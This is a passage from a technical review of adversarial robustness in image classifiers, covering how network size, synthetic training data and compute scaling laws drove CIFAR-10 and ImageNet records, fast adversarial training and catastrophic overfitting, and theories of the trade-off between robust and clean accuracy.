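WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million weights and WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million. In the three rows of the table with both scores, the larger network scores 3.11, 3.47 and 2.72 points higher. The 2023 scores differ by 3.38 points, but the larger network also had more synthetic images, so that gap reflects both network size and data.

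Network size matters less without extra images. With the LAS-AT method (2022), WideResNet-70-16 scores 57.61% on RobustBench, 1.35 points more than WideResNet-34-10. With the recipe of Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 beats WideResNet-34-20 by only 0.32 points. A large network seems to need many images to use its capacity. Even with a million synthetic images, Rebuffi and colleagues gained only 0.38 points in 2021 by going from 70 to 106 layers at the same width.

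The shape of the network also matters. Gowal and colleagues compared a WideResNet-46-15 with a WideResNet-28-20, which is shallower but wider and takes about as long to train. The deeper network scored 0.96 points higher without extra photographs and 0.66 points higher with them.

Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, studied network design more systematically and derived three rules for building robust networks. They report gains of 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4 to 9 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, redesigning WideResNet-70-16 raised its score from 65.02% to 66.33%. At the top of the leaderboard the gain was only 0.38 points, from 70.69% for the network of Wang and colleagues to 71.07% for a redesigned network of the same nominal size, trained with the same number of synthetic images. The larger gains on ImageNet suggest that design had received much less attention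 there, while the networks used on CIFAR-10 were already well tuned.

### Data and scale, or new ideas?

The sequence of records, starting from the 59.53% of Carmon and colleagues, roughly shows whether the gains after 2019 came mainly from more data and larger networks. The table splits the 2020 record into two steps because Gowal and colleagues also trained a network of the same size as Carmon and colleagues'.

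| Step | Robust accuracy | Gain | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, same size of network | 62.76% | 3.23 | Weight averaging, SiLU, better choice and use of extra photographs |
| 2020, larger network | 65.87% | 3.11 | Seven times as many weights |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 0.69 | New ways of altering the training images |
| 2023, February | 70.69% | 4.13 | 50 million synthetic images instead of photographs |
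| 2023, August | 71.07% | 0.38 | Network design |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 2.64 | Larger network, 300 million synthetic images |

Steps driven by a larger network or by synthetic images account for 9.88 of the 14.18 points, or about 70%. Part of the first step also belongs in this group, since a new selection of photographs added 0.8 points on the larger network, but the February 2023 step may include some gains from training settings. The split also depends on the order of the steps, because a larger network gains more when it has more images. Still, new training losses do not get a large share under any reasonable split. The 2024 record followed from scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from the amount of computation and data.

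Results without extra images, real or synthetic, support the same conclusion. The best such score on RobustBench rose from 57.14% in October 2020 to only 58.09% in the April 2026 copy of the table. On WideResNet-34-10, the best method of 2022 scored 4.96 points higher than TRADES did in 2019, and no later entry for that network has beaten it. Researchers may have put less effort into this setting once synthetic data was available, so further gains may have been possible.

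New losses have added little when tested alongside plenty of data. Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss, a 2024 method, reached 67.73% robust accuracy on WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million synthetic images, 0.42 points above Wang and colleagues with the same network and number of images. Other comparisons may overstate the benefit of a new loss. DyART, a 2023 method that concentrates on images close to the decision boundary, reached 63.89% on WideResNet-28-10, 10.81 points above TRADES, but the TRADES result comes from a network of a different size. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) also point out in *Does simple trump complex?* that the published DyART results relied on weight averaging and 10 million synthetic images. They removed both to study the loss by itself.

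New ideas still mattered. Training on images labelled by another classifier was new to this field in 2019, as was replacing photographs with generated images in 2021. Both allowed researchers to improve robustness by using more computation, which none of the new losses did to the same degree. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) goes further by guiding the classifier with the generator's internal representations of images as well as its output. The paper reports consistent gains across datasets and training settings, but RobustBench had no entry for the method in April 2026.

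## Could more computation close the gap?

Most of the gains since 2019 came from larger networks and more training images, both of which require more computation. If that pattern holds, enough computation might supply the missing quarter of robust accuracy. That depends on how much computation each training step takes and how much accuracy each increase in computation adds.

### Why adversarial training is expensive

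Researchers measure the computation used in training in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions. Each training step runs the network on an image (a forward pass) and then calculates the gradient (a backward pass). A backward pass for the weights takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes per image.

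Bartoldson and colleagues counted the computation in the same step with a ten-step PGD attack and the TRADES loss. Each attack step needs a forward pass and a gradient for the image alone, which takes about as much computation as another forward pass, so ten steps are equivalent to 20 forward passes. The attack also needs the network's output on the unaltered image, which adds one. The TRADES loss then takes two forward passes, one on the attacked image and one on the original, and a backward pass through both, which is equivalent to four more. The total is equivalent to 27 forward passes, nine times the ordinary amount. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) use a simpler count in *Fast is better than free*. They treat each attack step as taking as much computation as an ordinary training step, which puts the factor at about ten.

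*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarially training one large wide residual network takes more than 16 days on a machine with four V100 GPUs. Ordinary training would take a ninth as long, or under two days. A university group can't test many ideas when each training run takes 16 days.

### Cheaper attacks during training

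Adversarial training needs less computation if it uses fewer attack steps or reuses gradients. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) use one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the image, then update the weights and the attack together. Their method repeats this several times on each batch of images so that the attack can build up, and cuts the number of passes through the data by the same factor. They report training 7 to 30 times faster than other strong forms of adversarial training.

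Wong and colleagues went back to the one-step attack, which Mądry and colleagues had found useless for training at large radii. Their one change was to start the attack from a random point within the radius. Their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 are below. The "faster recipe" adds two general-purpose tricks: a learning rate that rises and then falls once, and lower-precision arithmetic.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Minutes |
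|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, original recipe | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |
| "Free", original recipe | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD, faster recipe | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |
| "Free", faster recipe | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
| One step, random start, faster recipe | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step, no random start, faster recipe | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |

The accuracies in the first two rows come from the original papers, which used other networks and a weaker test attack. Even so, the table suggests that most of the famous speed-up had little to do with the attack used in training. The general-purpose tricks and the change of network cut seven-step training from more than three days to 69 minutes. With the same tricks, one-step training was about six times faster still but scored 4.6 points lower. When Wong and colleagues aimed for only 45% robust accuracy, seven-step training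 took 17.5 minutes and one-step training took 6.3.

The last row shows a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy against a multi-step attack suddenly drops to about zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy against the one-step attack used in training rises. This is much more abrupt than robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines slowly late in training. A random start prevents catastrophic overfitting only with a suitable step size. With steps of 16/255 instead of 10/255, robust accuracy was again 0.00%.

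The likely cause is that the one-step attack tries too few points. Without a random start, or with a very long step, every attacked value ends up either unchanged or at the edge of the allowed range, and the network never trains on anything in between. It can then lower its training loss by getting only those few points right. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested a network in this state with one-step attacks of different sizes. The network held up well at 6/255 but badly at 2/255, although the smaller attack should be easier to resist.

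The method adjusts the length of its attack steps to how sharply the loss surface bends. Training already calculates one gradient to make the attack and another, at the attacked image, to update the weights. If the two agree, the surface is nearly straight and a long attack step is safe, but if they disagree, the method shortens the steps for the next batch. It also draws a random step length for each colour value. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, this method kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two earlier one-step methods that do well on CIFAR-10 kept less than 2%.

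None of these fast training methods sets records for robust accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues treat multi-step training as the upper bound that fast methods are meant to approach. Fast training is useful because it lets more groups work on the problem, but it would raise the record only if the saved computation could be used to gain more accuracy than is lost by training with a weaker attack.

### A formula for robust accuracy

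To find out what computation buys, Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 35.54 (the least realistic images) to 1.65 (the most realistic). Nearly always, a network saw each image only once. The whole study took 238 training runs and more than 10²² FLOPs. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

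$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss that comes from having too small a network, and the second the loss from having too few images. E is what remains when both are unlimited. Image quality changes two of the constants:

$$E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}$$

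The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28, where ε is an exponent, not the perturbation radius. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first five constants to 40 runs on the best images, and the other two to runs on three other image sets. The formula then accurately predicted the loss on two image sets they had held out. Since ε is positive and ζ is negative, lower-quality images raise the loss floor and reduce how much additional images can lower the loss.

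Doubling both the network size and the number of images makes training take four times as much computation. Because the exponents are small, this lowers each of the first two terms by only about 15%.

The cost itself follows a simple rule:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822 \times N \times D$$

Adversarial training takes about 7,822 FLOPs per weight per image, so a network with 100 million weights that sees 100 million images needs about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The usual constant for training a language model is 6 FLOPs per weight per token. Much of the difference arises because a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the image. Debenedetti and colleagues measured 77.6 billion FLOPs for one forward pass through a network of 266 million weights, or about 290 per weight. Multiplying that by the 27 forward passes of an adversarial training step gives a figure very close to 7,822.

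The formula and the rule for how much compute training takes together give the best way to split a compute budget between network size N and training set size D. For good images, N should grow as the budget to the power 0.48 and D as the budget to the power 0.52, so the two should grow at about the same rate. Researchers had found nearly the same rule for language models in 2022. In a separate fit to the worst set of images, the best network size grew as the budget to the power 0.73, because adding more bad images helps so little.

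By this standard, the record network of February 2023, with 267 million weights, was too large. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation on a network of 79 million weights, which let them train it on over three times as many images. The smaller network scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one, and takes less than a third of the computation to run. So part of the slow progress before 2024 came from using computation inefficiently, though correcting this added only about one percentage point.

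The network that set the 73.71% record has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. By the rule for estimating compute, training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly seven times the compute used for the 2023 record.

### The 90% ceiling and the 10³⁰ estimate

Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss (L) to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own networks, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. With unlimited N and D and perfect images (an FID of zero), the loss is 0.48, which gives the predicted ceiling of about 90% accuracy. This is close to the 90.46% they estimated for people looking at the same attacked images.

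Their published constants also give the accuracy at any budget, assuming the best split between network and images:

| Training budget (FLOPs) | Best generator in the study (FID 1.65) | Perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²⁴ | 79% | 84% |
| 10²⁷ | 82% | 87% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

These figures are for a 40-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack scores tend to be about a point lower. The 90% ceiling applies only to perfect images. With the best images Bartoldson and colleagues had, the formula levels off at about 84%. At 10²¹ FLOPs, replacing the best generator with a perfect one would improve robustness as much as using over a hundred times more computation.

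The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs for human-level accuracy comes from the right-hand column. For that much computation, the formula gives an ideal network with about 3 trillion weights, trained on about 45 trillion different images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the computation would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. At the same assumed speed, those chips would finish the 73.71% run in a little over two minutes.

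For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, so 10³⁰ is about 50,000 times as much. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and 10³⁰ is about 2,000 times that. Newer runs may be larger.

The figure of 10³⁰ is only a rough estimate, because the curve is almost flat there and a small change in the definition of human level changes the computation required by several powers of ten. With the same constants, 88% would need about 10²⁸ FLOPs and 89.5% about 10³⁵.

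The table also shows that, if the formula holds, a GPT-4-sized compute budget would raise CIFAR-10 robustness to about 80% with existing images. That much computation is available, but presumably nobody will spend it on a dataset of small images in ten classes.

Using one attack step instead of ten would cut the computation for a training step from 27 forward passes to about nine. By the formula, using the saved computation for a larger network and more images would gain roughly 1.2 points near the record. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, one-step training scored 4.6 points lower than seven-step training. Those were short runs on a small network, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that one-step training alone would not help break the record.

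### How far to trust the extrapolation

The formula has passed one test outside the range of its data. The largest run used to fit it took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. For the record network, which used about six times as many, the formula predicts 73.7% under PGD, and the measured result under AutoAttack was 73.71%. That prediction was very accurate, but the 10³⁰ estimate lies almost nine powers of ten beyond the record run.

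Bartoldson and colleagues fitted two other formulas, which give some idea of the uncertainty. One models how networks overfit to low-quality images. It puts the floor at a loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which makes the accuracy ceiling about 87%. The other draws a power law through the best loss at each budget. It has no floor, so it predicts no ceiling. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, with images from one of the better generators, the three formulas predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which correspond to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 78%. Bartoldson and colleagues say that the three approaches lead to similar conclusions, which is fair for how to split a budget today but much less so for how far more computation could eventually raise accuracy.

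Converting loss to accuracy adds more uncertainty. The straight-line fit reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and exceeds it at lower losses, so the true relationship can't be linear throughout. None of the networks used to fit the line came close to a loss of 0.48.

The study also covers only one family of networks, one training loss and one dataset. E is the loss that would remain if this recipe had unlimited resources, so it combines any limit in the problem itself with any limit in the recipe, and the fit can't separate them. A different kind of network could have a lower E, but the evidence for that is slight so far, since the large transformer of Wu and colleagues scored only 1.26 points above the record network.

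An earlier forecast shows how badly such fits can fail when the recipe changes. In December 2023 Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks, varying the size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, with or without a million synthetic images. They fitted a power law to the best AutoAttack score at each budget:

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

With so small an exponent, ten times the computation raises a score of 60% by only about 1.4 points. Debenedetti and colleagues' best network scored 60.14%, and reaching 73.71% from there would take hundreds of millions of times more computation, or about 800,000 times more if the exponent were 0.015. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% four months later with about 35 times the computation of the largest runs in the 2023 study. They had far more images and better ones, which a formula based on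 computation alone can't take into account. Debenedetti and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that accuracy grew much faster with computation when they added synthetic images.

They also could not reproduce an earlier result. Using the recipe from the 2021 DeepMind paper on generated data, they got 59.92% where that paper reported 63.58%, even after carefully checking the code and settings. Under their own power law, closing a gap of that size would take far more than a tenfold increase in computation. Small details of training can evidently matter as much as the amount of computation, so a formula fitted to one group's networks may not hold for another's.

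The finding that robustness improves slowly with scale looks solid, since it appears in both studies and the 2024 formula correctly predicted a new record. The evidence for the ceiling is weaker. Its closeness to the human estimate supports it, but the data can't rule out a ceiling several points higher or lower.

### Scaling on ImageNet

More computation has helped much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024; not the group that set the 2023 CIFAR-10 record) trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on about a billion captioned images from the web. It kept 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network in their comparison. The standstill since 2023 in RobustBench's ImageNet table, where the best score is 59.68%, is misleading because the table doesn't include this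 result.

Training in two stages reduced the computation the run needed. The long first stage used shrunken images and attacks of only one or two steps. The short second stage used full-size images and three-step attacks. In tests on a smaller network, one attack step in the first stage gave the same robustness as three steps, with half the computation. Shrinking the images to half their width and height cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points. Without the second stage, the same network scored 39.3% under PGD instead of 52.5%.

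The best use anyone has found for weak attacks seems to be training mostly with them, which takes less computation, and then finishing with a strong attack. Singh and colleagues had already shown that two-step attacks were enough to train strong ImageNet networks. The full run by Wang, Li and colleagues used about 12 times the computation of the previous best, and they estimate that using full-size pictures and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

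Their smaller experiments separate the effects of size and data. These are scores under a 20-step PGD attack, with the computation relative to the first row:

| Network | Training pictures | Relative computation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 1 | 52.5% |
| Large | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 3.4 | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 11 | 54.9% |
| Huge | plus 13 million from a larger ImageNet set | 16 | 60.5% |
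| Large | plus 400 million from the web | 18 | 62.2% |
| Huge | plus about 1 billion from the web | 77 | 68.2% |

Moving from the large to the huge network barely raised robust accuracy when training on ImageNet's own images, but raised it by 2.2 points with the larger ImageNet set. As on CIFAR-10, a larger network helps only when the training data grows too. From the table's first row to its last, robust accuracy rose by nearly 16 points for 77 times the computation, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase. The CIFAR-10 formula gives about 2.5 points for a tenfold increase at the current record. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of the gains levelling off.

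Part of the contrast probably comes from starting points, since researchers had put far less computation into robust ImageNet networks before 2023. The ImageNet radius is also half as large. The third difference, training data, bears directly on the CIFAR-10 slowdown. The web has billions of real photographs that suit ImageNet, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and researchers have to generate the rest. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a large penalty for imperfect images, so CIFAR-10 may be an unusually poor benchmark for learning how much scale can improve robustness.

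### Scaling studies from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the CIFAR-10 fit since 2024 with more computation or another family of networks. The newer studies measure other kinds of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold larger model lowered it by 13.4%. Here too, robustness grew only with the logarithm of scale. But the attacks were random changes, masks, altered objects, image corruptions and shifts of style, and none searched for the worst change within a radius. A model can do well on all of these and still fail completely under AutoAttack, so the study is weak evidence about the Lp problem.

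Results on text are more hopeful. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training a text classifier needs before a strong attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. For a spam filter, the computation this took grew roughly as the 0.6th power of the model's size, while the computation for the original training grew in direct proportion to size, so defence took a shrinking share of the total as models grew. Models trained against a weaker attack did not reach the target at any size, a problem similar to the one with one-step training on images. However, attacks on text have no Lp radius, and holding attack success under 10% on one task is a different problem from raising the worst-case score on CIFAR-10.

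Extra computation can also be used when a model answers, rather than during training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that this can greatly improve results on attacked inputs, provided that training has given the model some ability to apply its security instructions to such inputs. Most of its tests used small models that handle both images and text, so it is too early to say whether the same approach would improve the CIFAR-10 score.

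## Why do robust classifiers lose accuracy on ordinary images?

Adversarial training lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary images. If this loss is unavoidable, it might help explain why robust accuracy stopped rising quickly and why few people use robust networks.

### The size of the loss

On RobustBench, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.14% of ordinary images correctly, and the 2024 record network classifies 93.68% correctly. The undefended network listed there scores 94.78%, so the loss seems to have shrunk from 7.6 points to 1.1. But this comparison understates the record network's loss, because that network has about ten times as many weights as the undefended one. According to *VanillaBench*, which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, the undefended network's design reached 96.0% in the paper that introduced it, and the best ordinary classifiers reach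 99.50%.

The table gives *VanillaBench*'s figures for the model with the highest AutoAttack score on each test. The last column compares every robust model, old and new, with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, and averages the results.

| Test | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Best ordinary model | Gap | Average gap to a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.60% | 99.50% | 5.90 | 7.59 |
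| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 99.50% | 3.99 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 96.08% | 20.95 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 91.00% | 12.20 | 8.52 |

The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary classifiers is about twice as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker's radius is half as large. Robustness doesn't account for all of this gap, because some of the best ordinary classifiers were first trained on huge outside collections of photographs. The gap has also narrowed, with the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rising from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary score rose from 87.54% to 91.00%.

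Clean accuracy also caps robust accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues note, because an attacker can always leave the image alone.

### A case where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₁, and d weak ones:

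$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

Here N(ηy, 1) is a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1. Tsipras and colleagues use p = 0.95 as an example, so the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is only slightly better than chance, but there are many of them. If there are 10,000 and η is 0.03, their average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

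An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η (0.06) moves each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label, and the average then gives the wrong answer about 99.9% of the time. The attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean error is at most δ, then

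$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Robust classifiers lose clean accuracy because the attack makes inputs with different labels look alike. Suppose an input has label +1 and a correct strong feature. After the attack, its weak features look exactly like those of an input with label −1. An unattacked input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature looks the same, so any label that is right for one is wrong for the other. Inputs with a correct strong feature make up 95% of the data and those with a wrong one make up 5%, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

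With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both, which is the most robust accuracy the bound allows at 95% clean accuracy. More training data doesn't remove this tradeoff, because it comes from the data distribution itself.

The bound does not constrain less accurate classifiers. At the record network's 93.68% clean accuracy, for example, it would cap robust accuracy at 120%. Nobody knows what p would be for CIFAR-10, or whether photographs have this structure.

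*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises another objection, which is that the attacked inputs in this model are not proper adversarial examples. In its example, an input has label +1 but its strong feature points to −1. Once the attacker flips the weak feature too, both features point to −1, which is then the more likely label. With thousands of weak features, flipping them makes −1 more likely even when the strong feature is right, because together they outweigh it. The theorem's relevance to photographs therefore depends on whether a change of 8/255 can make another class the more likely label for a picture of a cat.

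### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212 for training images and 0.220 for test images, while the attack radius is 0.031. Any two training images of different classes therefore differ by at least 54 units out of 255 in some colour value, while the attacker can change each value by only 8.

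With classes this far apart, a perfect classifier exists. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest image that belongs to each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from every other. After an attack, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other, so the answer stays the same. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that classes at least 2r apart allow perfect accuracy against any change up to r. This result doesn't apply to the problem of Tsipras and colleagues because its classes overlap.

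The proof doesn't provide a way to find such a classifier, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. It needs the complete set of possible images in each class. With only 50,000 training images, a new picture of a cat may well be closer to a picture of a truck than to any of the cats. Separation is also a weak condition in L-infinity, since two photographs count as far apart if a single colour value differs a lot, as it probably does between most pairs of cat pictures. The measurement is good evidence that CIFAR-10 doesn't force a trade-off at 8/255, but it gives little indication of how hard the trade-off is to avoid.

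Experiments suggest that robust classifiers lose accuracy on ordinary images because they generalise poorly to images they were not trained on. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.84% of unaltered training images but only 83.51% of unaltered test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.51%. Rice and colleagues had reported a similar kind of gap.

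Yang and colleagues then tried dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy by 0.23 points with one setting of the TRADES loss. It raised clean accuracy by 1.69 points with plain adversarial training but lowered robust accuracy slightly.

### Too few training images

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that an accurate and robust classifier must exist, because people don't notice the adversarial changes and still label the images correctly. Neural networks are also flexible enough to represent complicated functions, so the paper attributes the loss of accuracy to limited data. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training increased error on ordinary images by less as the training set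 grew.

Training on extra, correctly labelled examples can make a model worse on ordinary ones. One explanation uses a linear model that predicts a number from three inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose the true weights of the first two inputs are 1 and 0, and both inputs are 0 in the only training example. Training selects the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two weights to 0.

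Now we add a correct example whose first two inputs are 1, whose third is 0, and whose answer is 1. The smallest weights that fit are then ½ and ½ for the first two inputs. The first weight is closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. The average error rises if the second input has more than three times the variance of the first in ordinary data. Adversarial training may do something similar, since it makes a network fit unusual directions of change, which can disturb its answers on ordinary images.

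More images, even unlabelled ones, should then reduce the loss in accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, the method of Carmon and colleagues, in which an ordinary classifier labels the extra images. They prove that for linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, its clean error is never higher than that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 they used the same 500,000 photographs as Carmon and colleagues and got the following results.

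| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, extra photographs | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, extra photographs | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra photographs raised the robust network's clean accuracy by 4.5 points. They also helped the ordinary network, so the gap between the two shrank only from 7.9 points to 4.6. The record-setting networks' clean accuracy also rose as researchers added images, and Wu and colleagues' large transformer beat RobustBench's undefended network by about a point.

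Results from Tsipras and colleagues seem to conflict with this. In their L2 experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, and began to harm it as they added more. A theoretical study by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, may reconcile the two findings. Against a weak attacker, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with more data, then shrinks and finally disappears, but it never disappears if the attacker is strong enough to change the true label. Min and colleagues checked this only in simulations. If it holds more generally, the two groups looked at different parts of the same curve.

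### The definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. Adversarial training pushes a network to give the same class probabilities everywhere within the radius, but the true probabilities may vary there. Suppose an image is a cat with probability 90%, and a slightly altered version is a cat with probability 75% because the change has blurred its ears. The usual robust error penalizes even a network that gives exactly these probabilities, so training on it produces a network that is too smooth.

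Their alternative, SCORE, compares the network with the truth at the altered image x′:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

B(x) is the set of images within the radius of x, p_d gives the true probabilities, and p_θ gives the network's. The usual error uses p_d(y|x) where SCORE uses p_d(y|x′). Under SCORE, the true probabilities have zero error, so robustness and accuracy no longer conflict.

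Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered images, so researchers can't minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues prove that if a proper distance replaces the KL divergence, SCORE is at most the usual robust error plus a constant that depends only on the data. In practice, their method replaces the KL divergence in the training loss with a squared difference.

On ResNet-18 with the TRADES loss, this change raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack barely moved, from 49.14% to 49.44%. On a WideResNet-70-16 with a million synthetic images, it raised clean accuracy from the earlier recipe's 86.94% to 88.57% and robust accuracy from 63.58% to 63.74%. The gain in clean accuracy is only about two points, and Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains in practice when data is limited.

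Their redefinition changes training but not the benchmark. They assume that the most likely label stays the same within the radius, and if so, the usual test of robust accuracy is already consistent.

### Blending a robust and an ordinary classifier

Another approach keeps the ordinary classifier and combines it with a robust one. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) averages the two classifiers' probabilities for each class, with weight α on the robust one and 1 − α on the ordinary one. The method relies on robust networks being much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack.

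Suppose the blend gives the robust classifier a weight of α = 0.6 and the ordinary classifier a weight of 0.4. An attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the ordinary classifier gives 100% for dog, while the robust classifier gives 85% for cat and 10% for dog. The blend scores cat at 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 and dog at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.46, so it correctly chooses cat. On an unaltered picture of a cat, the robust classifier might wrongly give 50% for dog and 30% for cat. The ordinary classifier gives 100% for cat, so the blend scores cat at 0.58 and dog at 0.30.

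Bai and colleagues strengthen this effect with a formula that exaggerates the difference between the robust network's confident and less confident answers. They choose the formula's three adjustable numbers by searching over 512 combinations, with no further training.

On RobustBench, *MixedNUTS* has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, 2023) describes an earlier system that uses an additional network to control the mixing and scores 95.23% and 68.06%. Both blends contain a robust WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. RobustBench lists two such networks on their own, with about 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.69% or 71.07% robust accuracy. Compared with them, *MixedNUTS* gains about 2 points of clean accuracy and loses about 1 to 1.4 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, where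 robust classifiers lose much more clean accuracy, it gains 7.86 clean points and loses 0.87 robust points.

Systems that blend a robust classifier with an ordinary one suggest that much of the accuracy loss comes from images on which the robust network is unsure, and that the ordinary classifier can correct many of those mistakes. Blending does not raise the record for robust accuracy, because nearly all of a blend's robustness under attack comes from its robust part.

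### Does the cost explain the slowdown?

The loss of clean accuracy doesn't seem to have held back progress on robust accuracy. RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy alone, so if the trade-off were the obstacle, researchers could raise the record by giving up some clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues' results suggest that this soon stops working. When they raised β, the weight on robustness in the TRADES loss, from 2 to 4 for a network trained with synthetic images, robust accuracy rose from 60.13% to 61.11%. Raising β to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 1.25 points without improving robust accuracy.

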